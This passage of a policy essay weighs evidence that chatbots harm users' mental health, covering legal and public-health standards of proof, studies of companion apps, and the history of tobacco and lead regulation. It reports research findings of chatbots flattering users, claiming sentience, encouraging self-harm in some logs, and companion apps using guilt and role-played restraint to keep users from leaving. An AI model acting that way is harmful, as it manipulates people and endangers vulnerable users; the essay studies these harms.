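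Defenders of literacy can reply that some harms depend on how people use a chatbot, and no design can remove them. Contractor and Reyes's students had the same chatbot, and some asked it to explain gene editing while others asked it for a finished essay. A school can provide a tutor that withholds answers, as the Turkish trial did, but a pupil can open another chatbot in the next tab. Fraud is an even clearer case, because a criminal who sets up a chatbot to extract money will not add safeguards to it. The victim's scepticism, which Fan and colleagues tried to strengthen, may then be the last protection.

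The disagreement therefore depends on whether the maker could reasonably remove the harm. If a companion chatbot pleads with users not to log off, its maker can remove that behavior, so it makes little sense to start by training teenagers to resist it. Essay-writing is harder to remove because the same ability makes a chatbot useful to everyone else. AI literacy also seems better suited to changing how people use AI than how much they use it. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), students with higher AI literacy relied on chatbots differently, but not less.

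### A course for the companion app's users

Suppose schools offer a course that reaches 60% of the invented app's 100,000 minors and changes the behaviour of 20% of those, so it helps 12,000 pupils, or 12%. The 20% is a reasonable guess, since Clerc and colleagues measured changes of 15 and 31 percentage points, but they did so on science problems and only two days after the workshop. The safer design would reach all 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults who would never take a school course.

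Reaching a pupil does not always prevent harm, so it helps to compare the number of cases the course and a design change would each prevent. If rates are equal at every age, as assumed earlier, 150 minors show signs of suicidal planning each week. If the 12,000 pupils are typical, 18 of those minors are among them, so the course prevents at most 18 cases. A design change that cut the rate by a fifth would prevent 30 cases among minors and 270 among adults. To prevent 30 cases among minors, the course would have to work completely for one in three of the pupils it reached.

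The 12,000 are probably not typical, because distressed teenagers who depend on the app may be the hardest to persuade and the most likely to miss school. At $20 a pupil, the course would cost schools $1.2 million and the company nothing. Unlike a redesign of one app, though, the course could teach pupils things they can apply to every other chatbot they use.

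## What evidence does each framing demand, and what is known about chatbots?

The example of the invented companion app assumes that the safer design prevents cases of suicidal planning. With a real chatbot, someone would have to prove this, and the framing determines how much proof is enough. Since 2025, researchers have learned a fair amount about how chatbots affect people's feelings and judgement, but much less about whether chatbots cause suicide or psychosis.

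### What each side has to prove

In American civil courts, a state attorney general and an injured user usually have to meet the same standard of proof, by showing that their case is more likely than not to be true. However, they have to prove different things to win.

An agency doesn't have to prove injury in a deception case, but in an unfairness case it must show that substantial injury is at least likely. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to a large number of people counts as substantial, so an agency can base a case on a slightly higher rate of harm among millions of users without identifying any of the victims.

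A person seeking compensation for a defective design must prove both general and specific causation, and often has to show that a safer alternative existed. General causation is whether an exposure can cause this kind of injury, and specific causation is whether it caused this person's injury. Plaintiffs usually need an expert witness for both, and a federal judge can exclude testimony based on unreliable methods.

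Health agencies weigh all the evidence together, and many use the nine considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. Hill asked how strong an association is, whether different studies find it, whether the exposure came first, whether more exposure brings more illness and whether experiments support it. He also asked whether the exposure is linked to one particular disease, whether there is a plausible mechanism, whether the claim fits what scientists already know and whether similar exposures have similar effects. An agency doesn't need all nine, but the exposure must have come before the illness.

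Hill thought the evidence required should depend on what people would lose if officials acted and turned out to be wrong. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, but officials would need very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoy. Supporters of precaution would go further and let officials act against a serious harm before anyone has established its cause. Critics reply that restricting a useful product can also hurt people, and that the evidence of that harm may be just as uncertain.

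### Why a risk can matter to a health agency and fail in court

Relative risk is the rate of an outcome among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. Suppose 10% of a population of one million uses a chatbot, and in a year 1.5% of users and 1% of non-users become seriously depressed. The relative risk is then 1.5.

| Group | People | Cases of depression | Cases expected without the chatbot |
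|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Non-users | 900,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 10,500 | 10,000 |

The chatbot caused 500 of the 1,500 cases among users, or 33%. The chance that an exposure caused an exposed person's case is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk. If nothing else distinguishes one depressed user from another, each has a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by the chatbot. A civil court requires a chance of more than half, which means a relative risk above 2, so all 1,500 users could sue and lose, even though the chatbot harmed 500 of them.

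A health agency would look at the 500 extra cases across the whole population, which make up 4.8% of the 10,500 cases. This share is *p*(RR − 1)/(1 + *p*(RR − 1)), where *p* is the proportion of people exposed, so it grows as the product spreads. If half the population used the chatbot, it would account for 20% of all cases, while each user's chance of proving a claim would still be 33%.

These formulas assume that the chatbot caused the whole difference between the groups, and that it added new cases without hastening any that would have happened anyway. If it also hastened some people's depression, it would have harmed more than a third of the depressed users. The 33% is an average, and a particular plaintiff may differ from the average user.

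Courts disagree about how strictly to require evidence that a product doubled the risk of harm. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected expert evidence about the morning sickness drug Bendectin partly because the studies did not show that it doubled the risk of birth defects. In 1992 New Jersey's Supreme Court had refused to make doubling a fixed rule, in a suit by the widow of an asbestos worker who had died of colon cancer. Studies in that case found a risk only about one and a half times the normal level, but the court said an expert could also consider facts about the man, such as whether he had other risk factors.

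Chat logs could do the same for a chatbot user. If a log shows the chatbot discouraging a teenager from confiding in a parent, the chatbot is more likely than average to have contributed to that teenager's injury. A record of suicidal thoughts from years before, which OpenAI says exists in the Raine case, makes it less likely that the chatbot contributed.

Real figures for AI use and depression are further from the legal threshold than the invented ones. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 people in spring 2025. About 10.3% used AI every day, and 32.0% of these daily users had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else, a relative risk of about 1.24. If AI caused the whole difference, it would account for 19% of the depression among daily users and 2.4% of all the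 depression in the survey.

AI may not have caused any of the depression associated with its use. The survey asked about AI use and mood at the same time, and the researchers say the results fit depression leading to AI use just as well. The link remained after they adjusted for age, income and other characteristics, but it appeared only for personal use, not for work or school, and was clear only among people aged 25 to 64. The survey covered no minors and found no significant link among those aged 18 to 24, so it offers little support for laws that focus on young people.

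### Users in crisis are not a count of injuries

The most widely quoted figures on chatbots and mental health come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the rate used for the invented app. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between categories. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two figures represent 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

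Like the invented app's 1,500, the 1.2 million cannot all be counted as harmed by the chatbot. According to a federal survey, about 1.4% of American adults made a suicide plan in 2023. A service with hundreds of millions of users would therefore have many suicidal users even if it affected none of them. To estimate harm, researchers would need the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or who use a different version of it, and OpenAI published neither.

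OpenAI also says that its system, like the invented app's detector, flags some people by mistake. It may miss others who only hint at their plans.

OpenAI's tests of its chatbot's replies are more useful to a plaintiff than its counts of users. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations about suicide found 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, the model in several of the lawsuits. That suggests a safer design was possible. California lets plaintiffs use later safety improvements as evidence in strict liability claims, though not to prove negligence. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and better replies in a test don't show that a safer model would have prevented a death.

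In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, according to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. Younger adolescents reported this more often. If the answers are accurate, they describe a product failure and not just distress among users. Researchers would still need chat logs to check what the chatbots wrote, and medical records to learn what happened afterwards.

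### Chat logs and delusions

Researchers know little about how often chatbots worsen delusions. They know more about what happens in bad cases because of *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, for which Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The team used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand.

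The chatbots flattered or affirmed users in more than 70% of their messages. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for about twice as long as they did after other messages. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbots encouraged violent thoughts.

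These percentages describe 19 people who came forward because something had gone wrong, many of them through a support group, so they cannot be applied to chatbot users in general. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses for the participants and no comparison group. Affectionate messages may lengthen conversations, or people who are already absorbed may both write more and become more affectionate. The language model's labels agreed only moderately with human judgement. The logs are still good evidence that these exchanges happened, which is the first thing a plaintiff or a regulator has to show.

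Psychiatrists are cautious about the term "AI psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, describes it as a label for symptoms that appeared or worsened during chatbot use, not an established diagnosis. It says the reports so far cannot show that chatbots caused the symptoms. Many of the best-known cases come from the press, and *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* warns that these accounts depend on how journalists and relatives interpreted events.

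The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* shows why specific causation is hard to prove. The patient's doctors attributed the psychosis to drug use, but thought the chatbot had affected the patient's behaviour and willingness to accept treatment. A court would have to decide how much of the injury the chatbot caused, while a health agency could advise doctors to ask psychotic patients about their chatbot use without settling that question.

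### Experiments on chatbot design

Experiments on particular features are closer to what a design defect claim needs. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted one language model's internal calculations to make it more or less eager to form a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different settings and had them talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

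People using the relationship-seeking versions felt about 10 points more understood on a 100-point scale, and about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Over the month, these versions' lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points to 4. Attachment was highest with a moderately friendly chatbot and lower with an extremely friendly one. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health. Because the researchers assigned the design at random, it very likely caused the differences in attachment, but those differences are modest, and sadness at the end of a chat falls well short of an injury a court would compensate.

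Commercial apps use cruder methods to hold people's attention. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps by having a language model pose as a user and say goodbye 200 times on each. Five of the apps responded manipulatively in 37.4% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Their tactics included guilt, hints of a secret and role-played physical restraint. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never responded manipulatively, which suggests that a companion app can let people leave.

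The researchers then tested the same tactics on 1,161 American adults who had just talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. People who received a polite goodbye stayed for an average of 16 seconds, while those who were told that the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement better than enjoyment did. This is strong evidence for an unfairness case that the tactic works on people who are trying to leave, but an extra 82 seconds isn't a substantial injury. The FTC would need evidence that repeated manipulation harms people's sleep, finances or health.

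Flattery can also affect judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models and found they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. The flattering chatbot made people about 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people also trusted the flattering replies more, so a company that follows its users' ratings has little reason to make its chatbot less flattering.

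In another of the experiments, people told that a reply came from an AI were influenced as much as people told it came from a human. This suggests that laws that rely on reminding users they are talking to a machine may do little to protect them from bad advice. All these results come from single interactions, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

### Loneliness over weeks and months

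OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the first large trial of extended chatbot use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels on these measures.

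Participants chose how long to talk, however, and people whose lives were getting worse may have talked more, so this finding is weaker than one based on random assignment. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. The abstract of that version reports that voice chatbots seemed to help at first and that the advantage shrank with heavy use. Another version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from any of the randomly assigned conditions. Until the two are reconciled, neither side should rely on the trial as proof that voice helps or harms.

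A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports automated checks on more than three million conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. A small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. An average across all users could therefore hide serious problems in a small minority.

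In a newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random, and blocked more than 30 assistants to enforce it. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, about enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. That group also saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks later among the 442 who answered a follow-up survey.

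Two weeks without AI made no significant difference to participants' emotional state or wider well-being. Participants also knew which group they were in, which can affect how people answer questions about loneliness. But 84% of them used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and some said they had started asking friends and colleagues for help instead. If the effect on loneliness is real, it comes from ordinary use that laws on companion chatbots would not cover.

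Long-term studies of companion users are less conclusive. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged had slightly lower well-being, which the researchers attributed mainly to spending less time with other people. But they measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so they cannot tell which changed first. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had also dropped out.

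*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected instead came before increased chatbot use. Both may be true, since a lonely person could turn to a chatbot and then see even less of other people.

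### Evidence that chatbots help

Companies and some users argue that chatbots do good, and a few trials support that claim. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness temporarily, more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a human stranger. College students who used a wellness companion for six weeks also reported better well-being than students who didn't. But in another study, texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen fellow student.

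Moore and colleagues cite a trial in which symptoms fell significantly more among adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot than among people on a waiting list. This is the best evidence of medical benefit, but the chatbot was built for treatment, so the trial is weak evidence about general assistants or apps that sell friendship.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) found that about a fifth of American adolescents and young adults have asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 91.7% rated the advice somewhat or very helpful, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026). The flattery experiments show that people may like bad advice, so these ratings aren't evidence that users got better. But they do mean that withdrawing chatbots from teenagers would take away something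 many of them value.

### How a health agency might judge it

An agency applying Hill's considerations to loneliness would find some support for a causal link. Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment, and chatbots could plausibly make people lonelier by displacing time with other people. However, the effects are small and the evidence on dose is mixed. Heavier users did worse in the MIT trial, but Zhao and colleagues found that the effect of quitting did not depend on how much time people had spent with AI each day. A cautious agency could reasonably conclude that regular use makes some people slightly lonelier.

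The evidence on suicide and psychosis consists mostly of case reports, chat logs and a plausible mechanism. None of these studies estimates a relative risk for either outcome, and the trials were far too small to do so. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, we would expect about one suicide in every hundred 28-day trials of 981 people.

Hill advised considering what people would lose from a restriction. Users would lose almost nothing if companion chatbots stopped begging them to stay, so modest evidence is enough to justify banning that tactic. Barring all teenagers from companion chatbots would take away any benefits along with the harms, so it needs better evidence than anyone has now.

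### Who holds the missing data

AI companies can link conversation logs to users' histories and survey answers, as OpenAI did for Phang and colleagues, while outside researchers mostly depend on volunteers. There are four main ways to make companies share more of this data.

| Route | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery in lawsuits | Internal tests, rejected designs and the plaintiff's full chat logs | Users who never sue, and anything a judge keeps secret |
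| Compulsory inquiry by an agency | Comparable answers from several companies, before anyone has proved harm | Questions the agency didn't think to ask, and recent product changes |
| Incident reporting | Early warnings and patterns across many cases | Cases that nobody notices, and the number of unaffected users |
| Researcher access | Rates of harm, trends and comparison groups | Internal decisions, and events outside the app |

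Discovery can sometimes produce records from many people who are not suing. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a federal judge in January 2026 upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The parties can use them only for the lawsuit, so health researchers cannot study them. The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots could produce a public report, but the agency must protect trade secrets and may publish only summaries.

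Incident reports are most useful for flagging possible harms. The FDA warns that reports of injuries from medical devices cannot by themselves show how common an injury is, because many injuries go unreported and nobody knows how many people used the device without trouble. California's future reports on crisis referrals will have the same weakness. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on both confirmed and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities, and to publish safety experiments whatever the results.

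Even full access to chat logs wouldn't show researchers which users had died, the outcome that matters most. A company usually doesn't learn of a user's death, and a coroner may not know that the person used a chatbot. Researchers would have to link accounts to death records, with strict privacy protection and a way to handle false names and ages.

The benefit could be large. If the invented app's million users died by suicide at the ordinary American rate, about 140 would die each year. At a relative risk of 1.5, 210 would die, a difference far larger than chance would normally produce. Because the app may attract people already at higher risk, a randomised comparison of two versions would again be fairer than a comparison with the general population. If half the users had the riskier design and half had one without the extra risk, researchers would expect about 105 deaths in the first group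 and 70 in the second. Technology companies routinely run such comparisons to see which version keeps people using a product longer, but no AI company appears to have published one that counts deaths.

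## What did tobacco and lead show about who acts and who pays?

By 1962, more than 7,000 publications dealt with smoking and health, and researchers knew far more about cigarettes than they now know about chatbots. That evidence did not settle who should act on it, and Congress did not give a health regulator power over cigarettes until 2009. Lead paint stayed legal in American homes until 1978, although an Australian doctor had described children poisoned by it in 1904.

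### How a warning label came to protect cigarette makers

In January 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General reported that smoking was a serious enough hazard to warrant "appropriate remedial action", but did not say what that action should be. The historian Sarah Milov told History.com that the tobacco industry wanted any regulation to come from Congress because it expected lawmakers to protect its interests.

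The FTC acted first and treated cigarettes as a consumer protection problem. It concluded that cigarette advertising was deceptive and that companies had to warn the public, according to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*. Its rule would have required every packet and advertisement from January 1965 to disclose that smoking is "dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases".

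Congress asked the FTC to wait, and in July 1965 it passed the *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965). The act required packets to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health", which mention neither cancer nor death. It barred state and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packets or, before July 1969, any health statement in advertisements. According to the University of Delaware Library's *Cigarette labeling*, the FTC's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, had asked the Senate to leave the agency free to act.

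In 1969 Congress strengthened the warning label on cigarettes and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. It also widened the law's preemption clause, the part that overrides state law. Under the new clause, no state could impose a "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes.

Tobacco companies had been fighting lawsuits since the 1950s, but they do not seem to have used the law as a defence until Rose Cipollone sued three of them in 1983. Cipollone had smoked since 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. A jury awarded her husband $400,000 because one company, Liggett, had broken promises in its advertising before 1966. The jury gave her estate nothing because it held her 80% responsible for her illness.

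In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a damages award counts as a state "requirement". A majority thought it could, because the threat of paying compensation can control a company's conduct as effectively as a regulation. Two justices would have blocked all of the family's claims and three would have blocked none, so the other four decided the outcome by asking whether each claim depended on a state duty about health in advertising or promotion.

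| Claim about conduct after 1969 | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements needed more or clearer warnings | Blocked | The duty concerns health and advertising |
| Advertisements undermined the official warning | Blocked | The same |
| The company broke an express promise | Survived | The company took on that duty voluntarily |
| The company lied about the facts | Survived | Everyone has a general duty not to deceive |
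| Companies conspired to hide the dangers | Survived | Everyone has a general duty not to conspire to commit fraud |
| A safer design was available | Survived | The companies conceded that the clause did not cover design |

The warning label, meant to inform smokers, therefore also protected cigarette companies in court. A smoker could not argue that the warning was too weak, because Congress had chosen its wording. The companies could also tell juries that anyone who kept smoking after 1966 had read the warning and accepted the risk. Cipollone's son dropped the case soon after the ruling, and the family never collected any money.

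The preemption clause caused this damage, and a warning law doesn't need one as broad. When Congress required warnings on smokeless tobacco in 1986, it stopped states from adding their own but expressly preserved lawsuits for damages. Cigarette smokers could also still sue for fraud. In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), smokers in Maine sued under the state's consumer protection law, claiming that the words "light" and "lowered tar and nicotine" had misled them, and the U.S. Supreme Court let the case proceed by five votes to four. Plaintiffs were in a better position if they could point to a false statement and not just a missing warning.

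### The states' suits and the 1998 settlement

In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general sued the tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to Hering's *Tobacco* (2018). The companies had usually defeated individual smokers' lawsuits by arguing that smoking was a choice. That argument was weaker against a state, which had made no such choice but was paying the hospital bills.

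Other states added claims of fraud, unfair competition and racketeering. Minnesota alleged that the companies had conspired to suppress research and keep safer cigarettes off the market. Florida passed a law in 1994 that let it prove causation with statistics and stopped the companies from blaming the smokers. Statistical proof overcomes the obstacle that a low relative risk creates for individual plaintiffs. In the earlier example of 1,500 depressed chatbot users, a state that had paid to treat them all could ask for the cost of the 500 extra cases without identifying which ones they were.

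By the summer of 1997, forty states had sued the tobacco companies. The states and the main companies then proposed a deal that needed Congress's approval. The companies would have paid an estimated $368 billion over 25 years in return for immunity from class actions, no punitive damages for past conduct and a cap of $5 billion a year on individual claims. Senators drafted a tougher version worth $516 billion that dropped the immunity, and it failed.

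In November 1998, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which did not need a vote in Congress. The other four states had already settled separately. The companies agreed to pay the states billions of dollars every year in perpetuity, and the states gave up their past and future claims for the costs of smoking. The companies also accepted limits on marketing, including bans on:

- cartoon characters and any marketing aimed at young people
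- billboards and advertisements on public transport
- payments to show cigarettes in films, television programmes and video games

The agreement closed the industry's research council and its main lobbying body, the Tobacco Institute. It also made the companies create a searchable website of the documents they had handed over in the lawsuits, and the University of California, San Francisco, now keeps those documents permanently. I think publishing them was among the settlement's most valuable terms, because it let researchers and later plaintiffs study what the companies had known. The families who settled with Character.AI in January 2026 got no comparable public record, as far as the announced terms show.

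A settlement can include restrictions that a legislature could not impose. Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Harm Abatement*, point out that courts had struck down state laws with marketing limits similar to those the tobacco companies accepted. By agreeing to them, the companies gave up the constitutional challenge. But lawyers for the two sides write the rules in a settlement, with less input from experts and the public than a legislature would normally have. The paper's example is an opioid distributor settlement that critics blame for making medicines for opioid addiction harder to obtain.

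### Who paid, and where the money went

The settlement payments reached about $171 billion by the end of 2025, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. Smokers paid much of that, because the largest manufacturers raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as the states accepted the settlement. It therefore worked partly like a tax on cigarettes. Sales fell by about 6% the following year, which was good for public health, but the settlement did little to punish the companies.

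The arrangement also gave the states a financial interest in the companies' survival. Smaller manufacturers that hadn't signed could undercut those that had, so the states passed laws requiring the non-signers to put money in escrow for each cigarette they sold. In 2003 an Illinois judge told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a judgment over light cigarettes. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, and more than 30 attorneys general supported a smaller bond.

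The agreement put no restrictions on how states could spend the money, and most of them spent little of it on preventing smoking. In the 2026 financial year the states expected $21.7 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes, and budgeted $728.6 million of it, or 3.4%, for helping people quit or never start, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. That was 22% of what the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends, and only Maine met the recommendation. Settlement payments made up about $7 billion of the revenue, so the prevention budget would be only about a tenth of those payments even if all of it came from them.

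Spending was slightly higher in 2002, at $749.7 million, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*, and inflation has since cut the value of each dollar by almost half. By 2012 spending had fallen to $456.7 million. The states faced recessions and other demands on their budgets, and the agreement did not entitle their health departments to any of the money. The settlement also created a foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, which had dedicated funding from the companies for its campaigns against youth smoking.

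### The FDA's long route to cigarettes

In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the FDA could not regulate cigarettes as devices, and the ruling was partly a delayed effect of the 1965 label. The FDA had found cigarettes unsafe, and its statute required it to keep unsafe devices off the market, so the majority reasoned that if the FDA had authority over cigarettes, it would have to ban them. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. The majority concluded that Congress had kept tobacco regulation for itself.

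In 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority to set standards for tobacco products and restrict their marketing, but not to ban all cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. Makers of new products need the agency's permission, and it must decide whether selling them is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". It has to consider the whole population, including smokers who might switch to something less harmful and young people who might start.

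A similar test for companion chatbots would weigh their benefits, which Bernstein's three conditions leave out. The 2009 law also exempted products already on the market in February 2007 from review, so ordinary cigarettes stayed on sale while makers of e-cigarettes had to apply. If lawmakers exempted existing chatbots from approval, they would likewise favour the products that prompted the rules.

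### What reduced smoking

About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 10% do now. No one can say exactly how much of the fall each measure caused, because states and countries often introduced several at once. Researchers have compared places and periods with different rules to estimate a rough ranking of the measures' effects.

| Measure | Estimated effect | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
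| Higher prices | A 10% rise cuts consumption by about 4% in rich countries, and by more among young people | Companies can offset a tax with discounts |
| Smoke-free workplaces | The share of employees who smoke falls by 3.8 percentage points, and those who continue smoke about 3 fewer cigarettes a day | Many studies had no comparison workplace |
| Advertising bans | A comprehensive ban cuts consumption by about 6%, and a partial ban does little | Countries that ban advertising may differ in other ways |
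| Picture warnings | Estimates range from less than 0.1 to almost 5 percentage points off the smoking rate | The methods give very different answers |

The workplace figures come from Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz's 2002 review of 26 studies. The advertising estimate comes from Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka, who compared 22 rich countries. Partial advertising bans achieve so little because companies can move their budgets to media the ban doesn't cover. The FDA produced the low estimate for picture warnings, and economists who studied Canada produced the high one.

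The American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising had the unintended effect of ending a requirement that stations air anti-smoking messages. From 1967, regulators had made stations that carried cigarette commercials broadcast these messages for free, and consumption per adult fell each year until 1970. After the commercials ended in 1971, consumption rose for the next three years. The timing doesn't prove that the messages had reduced smoking, but it suggests that the ban hurt the industry less than Congress intended.

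Taxes and smoke-free rules affect every smoker, including those who ignore advice. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids estimates that adding $1.50 to the tax on a pack in every state would lead 860,300 adults to quit within a year, about 3% of American smokers. The estimate comes from an advocacy group's model, but economists generally agree that higher prices reduce smoking. Information still helped, because voters who had learned that smoking kills were more willing to support taxes and bans.

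### Lead as a problem of families, products and pollution

The American paint industry knew early that its product was dangerous. In 1910 Congress considered a bill to label products containing white lead, the main pigment in paint, with a skull and crossbones and the words "White lead: poison." The manufacturers' lawyer objected that this would frighten customers, and the bill failed. The California Court of Appeal's *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017) gives this history in detail. In 1929 the maker of Dutch Boy paint published a book in which children painted their playroom with white lead.

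When doctors reported poisoned children, the lead industry preferred to blame poor housing and careless parents. Speakers at the Lead Industries Association's annual meeting in 1935 acknowledged thousands of cases a year, which fell disproportionately on poor and minority children. In the 1950s the association's health director described lead poisoning as a slum problem that called for better-educated parents. Under that framing, the remedies were lessons for mothers and repairs by landlords, and manufacturers could go on selling the paint.

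Other countries acted decades earlier. An international labour convention of 1921 banned white lead from most indoor painting to protect painters, and the countries that adopted it protected children as well. In 1922, Queensland in Australia banned lead paint from places young children could reach.

The United States eventually treated lead paint as a hazardous consumer product, and in 1978 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned the sale of household paint containing more than 0.06% lead. The ban stopped the problem from growing but left the old paint on the walls of existing homes. According to evidence in the California case, more than a third of these homes have lead in their dust even when the paint is intact.

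Petrol was another large source of lead, and regulators treated it as pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first required unleaded petrol in the 1970s, mainly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce smog. It also ordered refiners to cut the lead in ordinary petrol for health reasons. Manufacturers challenged that order, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 1976, ruling that the EPA could act on a significant risk of harm without first proving injuries. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

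Between 1976 and 1980, Americans' average blood lead fell by 37%, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. Among children aged one to five, the average fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 0.8 in 2011 to 2016, a drop of roughly 95%. Petrol did not account for all of this, because manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans and older houses were disappearing. Children benefited from these changes without their parents having to learn anything.

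### Screening children or removing the lead

A blood test can detect lead only after a child has absorbed it, and the damage to the brain is permanent. In a trial that began in the 1990s, researchers gave 780 toddlers with raised lead levels either a drug that removes lead from the blood or a placebo. The drug lowered blood lead, but three years later the treated children did no better than the placebo group on tests of thinking and behaviour. Screening is still useful because it shows officials which homes to repair, but it identifies those homes only after a child has been exposed.

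Rhode Island combined the two approaches. It set up statewide blood tests and education programmes in 1991, and in 2002 it passed a law requiring landlords of older rental homes to correct lead hazards. The share of children under six with lead poisoning fell from 20.5% in 1995 to 5% in 2004, according to the Rhode Island Supreme Court's *State v. Lead Industries, Ass'n, Inc* (2008). That was still more than double the national average. These measures don't account for the whole fall, because lead levels were dropping across the country and most of the decline came before landlords had the new duties.

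Companion chatbots raise a similar choice. Detecting suicidal messages is a form of screening, while a safer design is closer to removing lead paint from old houses, though a software update is much easier.

### Two lawsuits over the same paint

Rhode Island and a group of Californian cities and counties both sued paint companies for creating a public nuisance. They wanted abatement, meaning that a court would order a programme to reduce a continuing public harm or make the companies pay for one. Public nuisance was attractive because no child had to prove which company's paint had caused an injury, and because manufacturers had stopped selling lead paint decades before.

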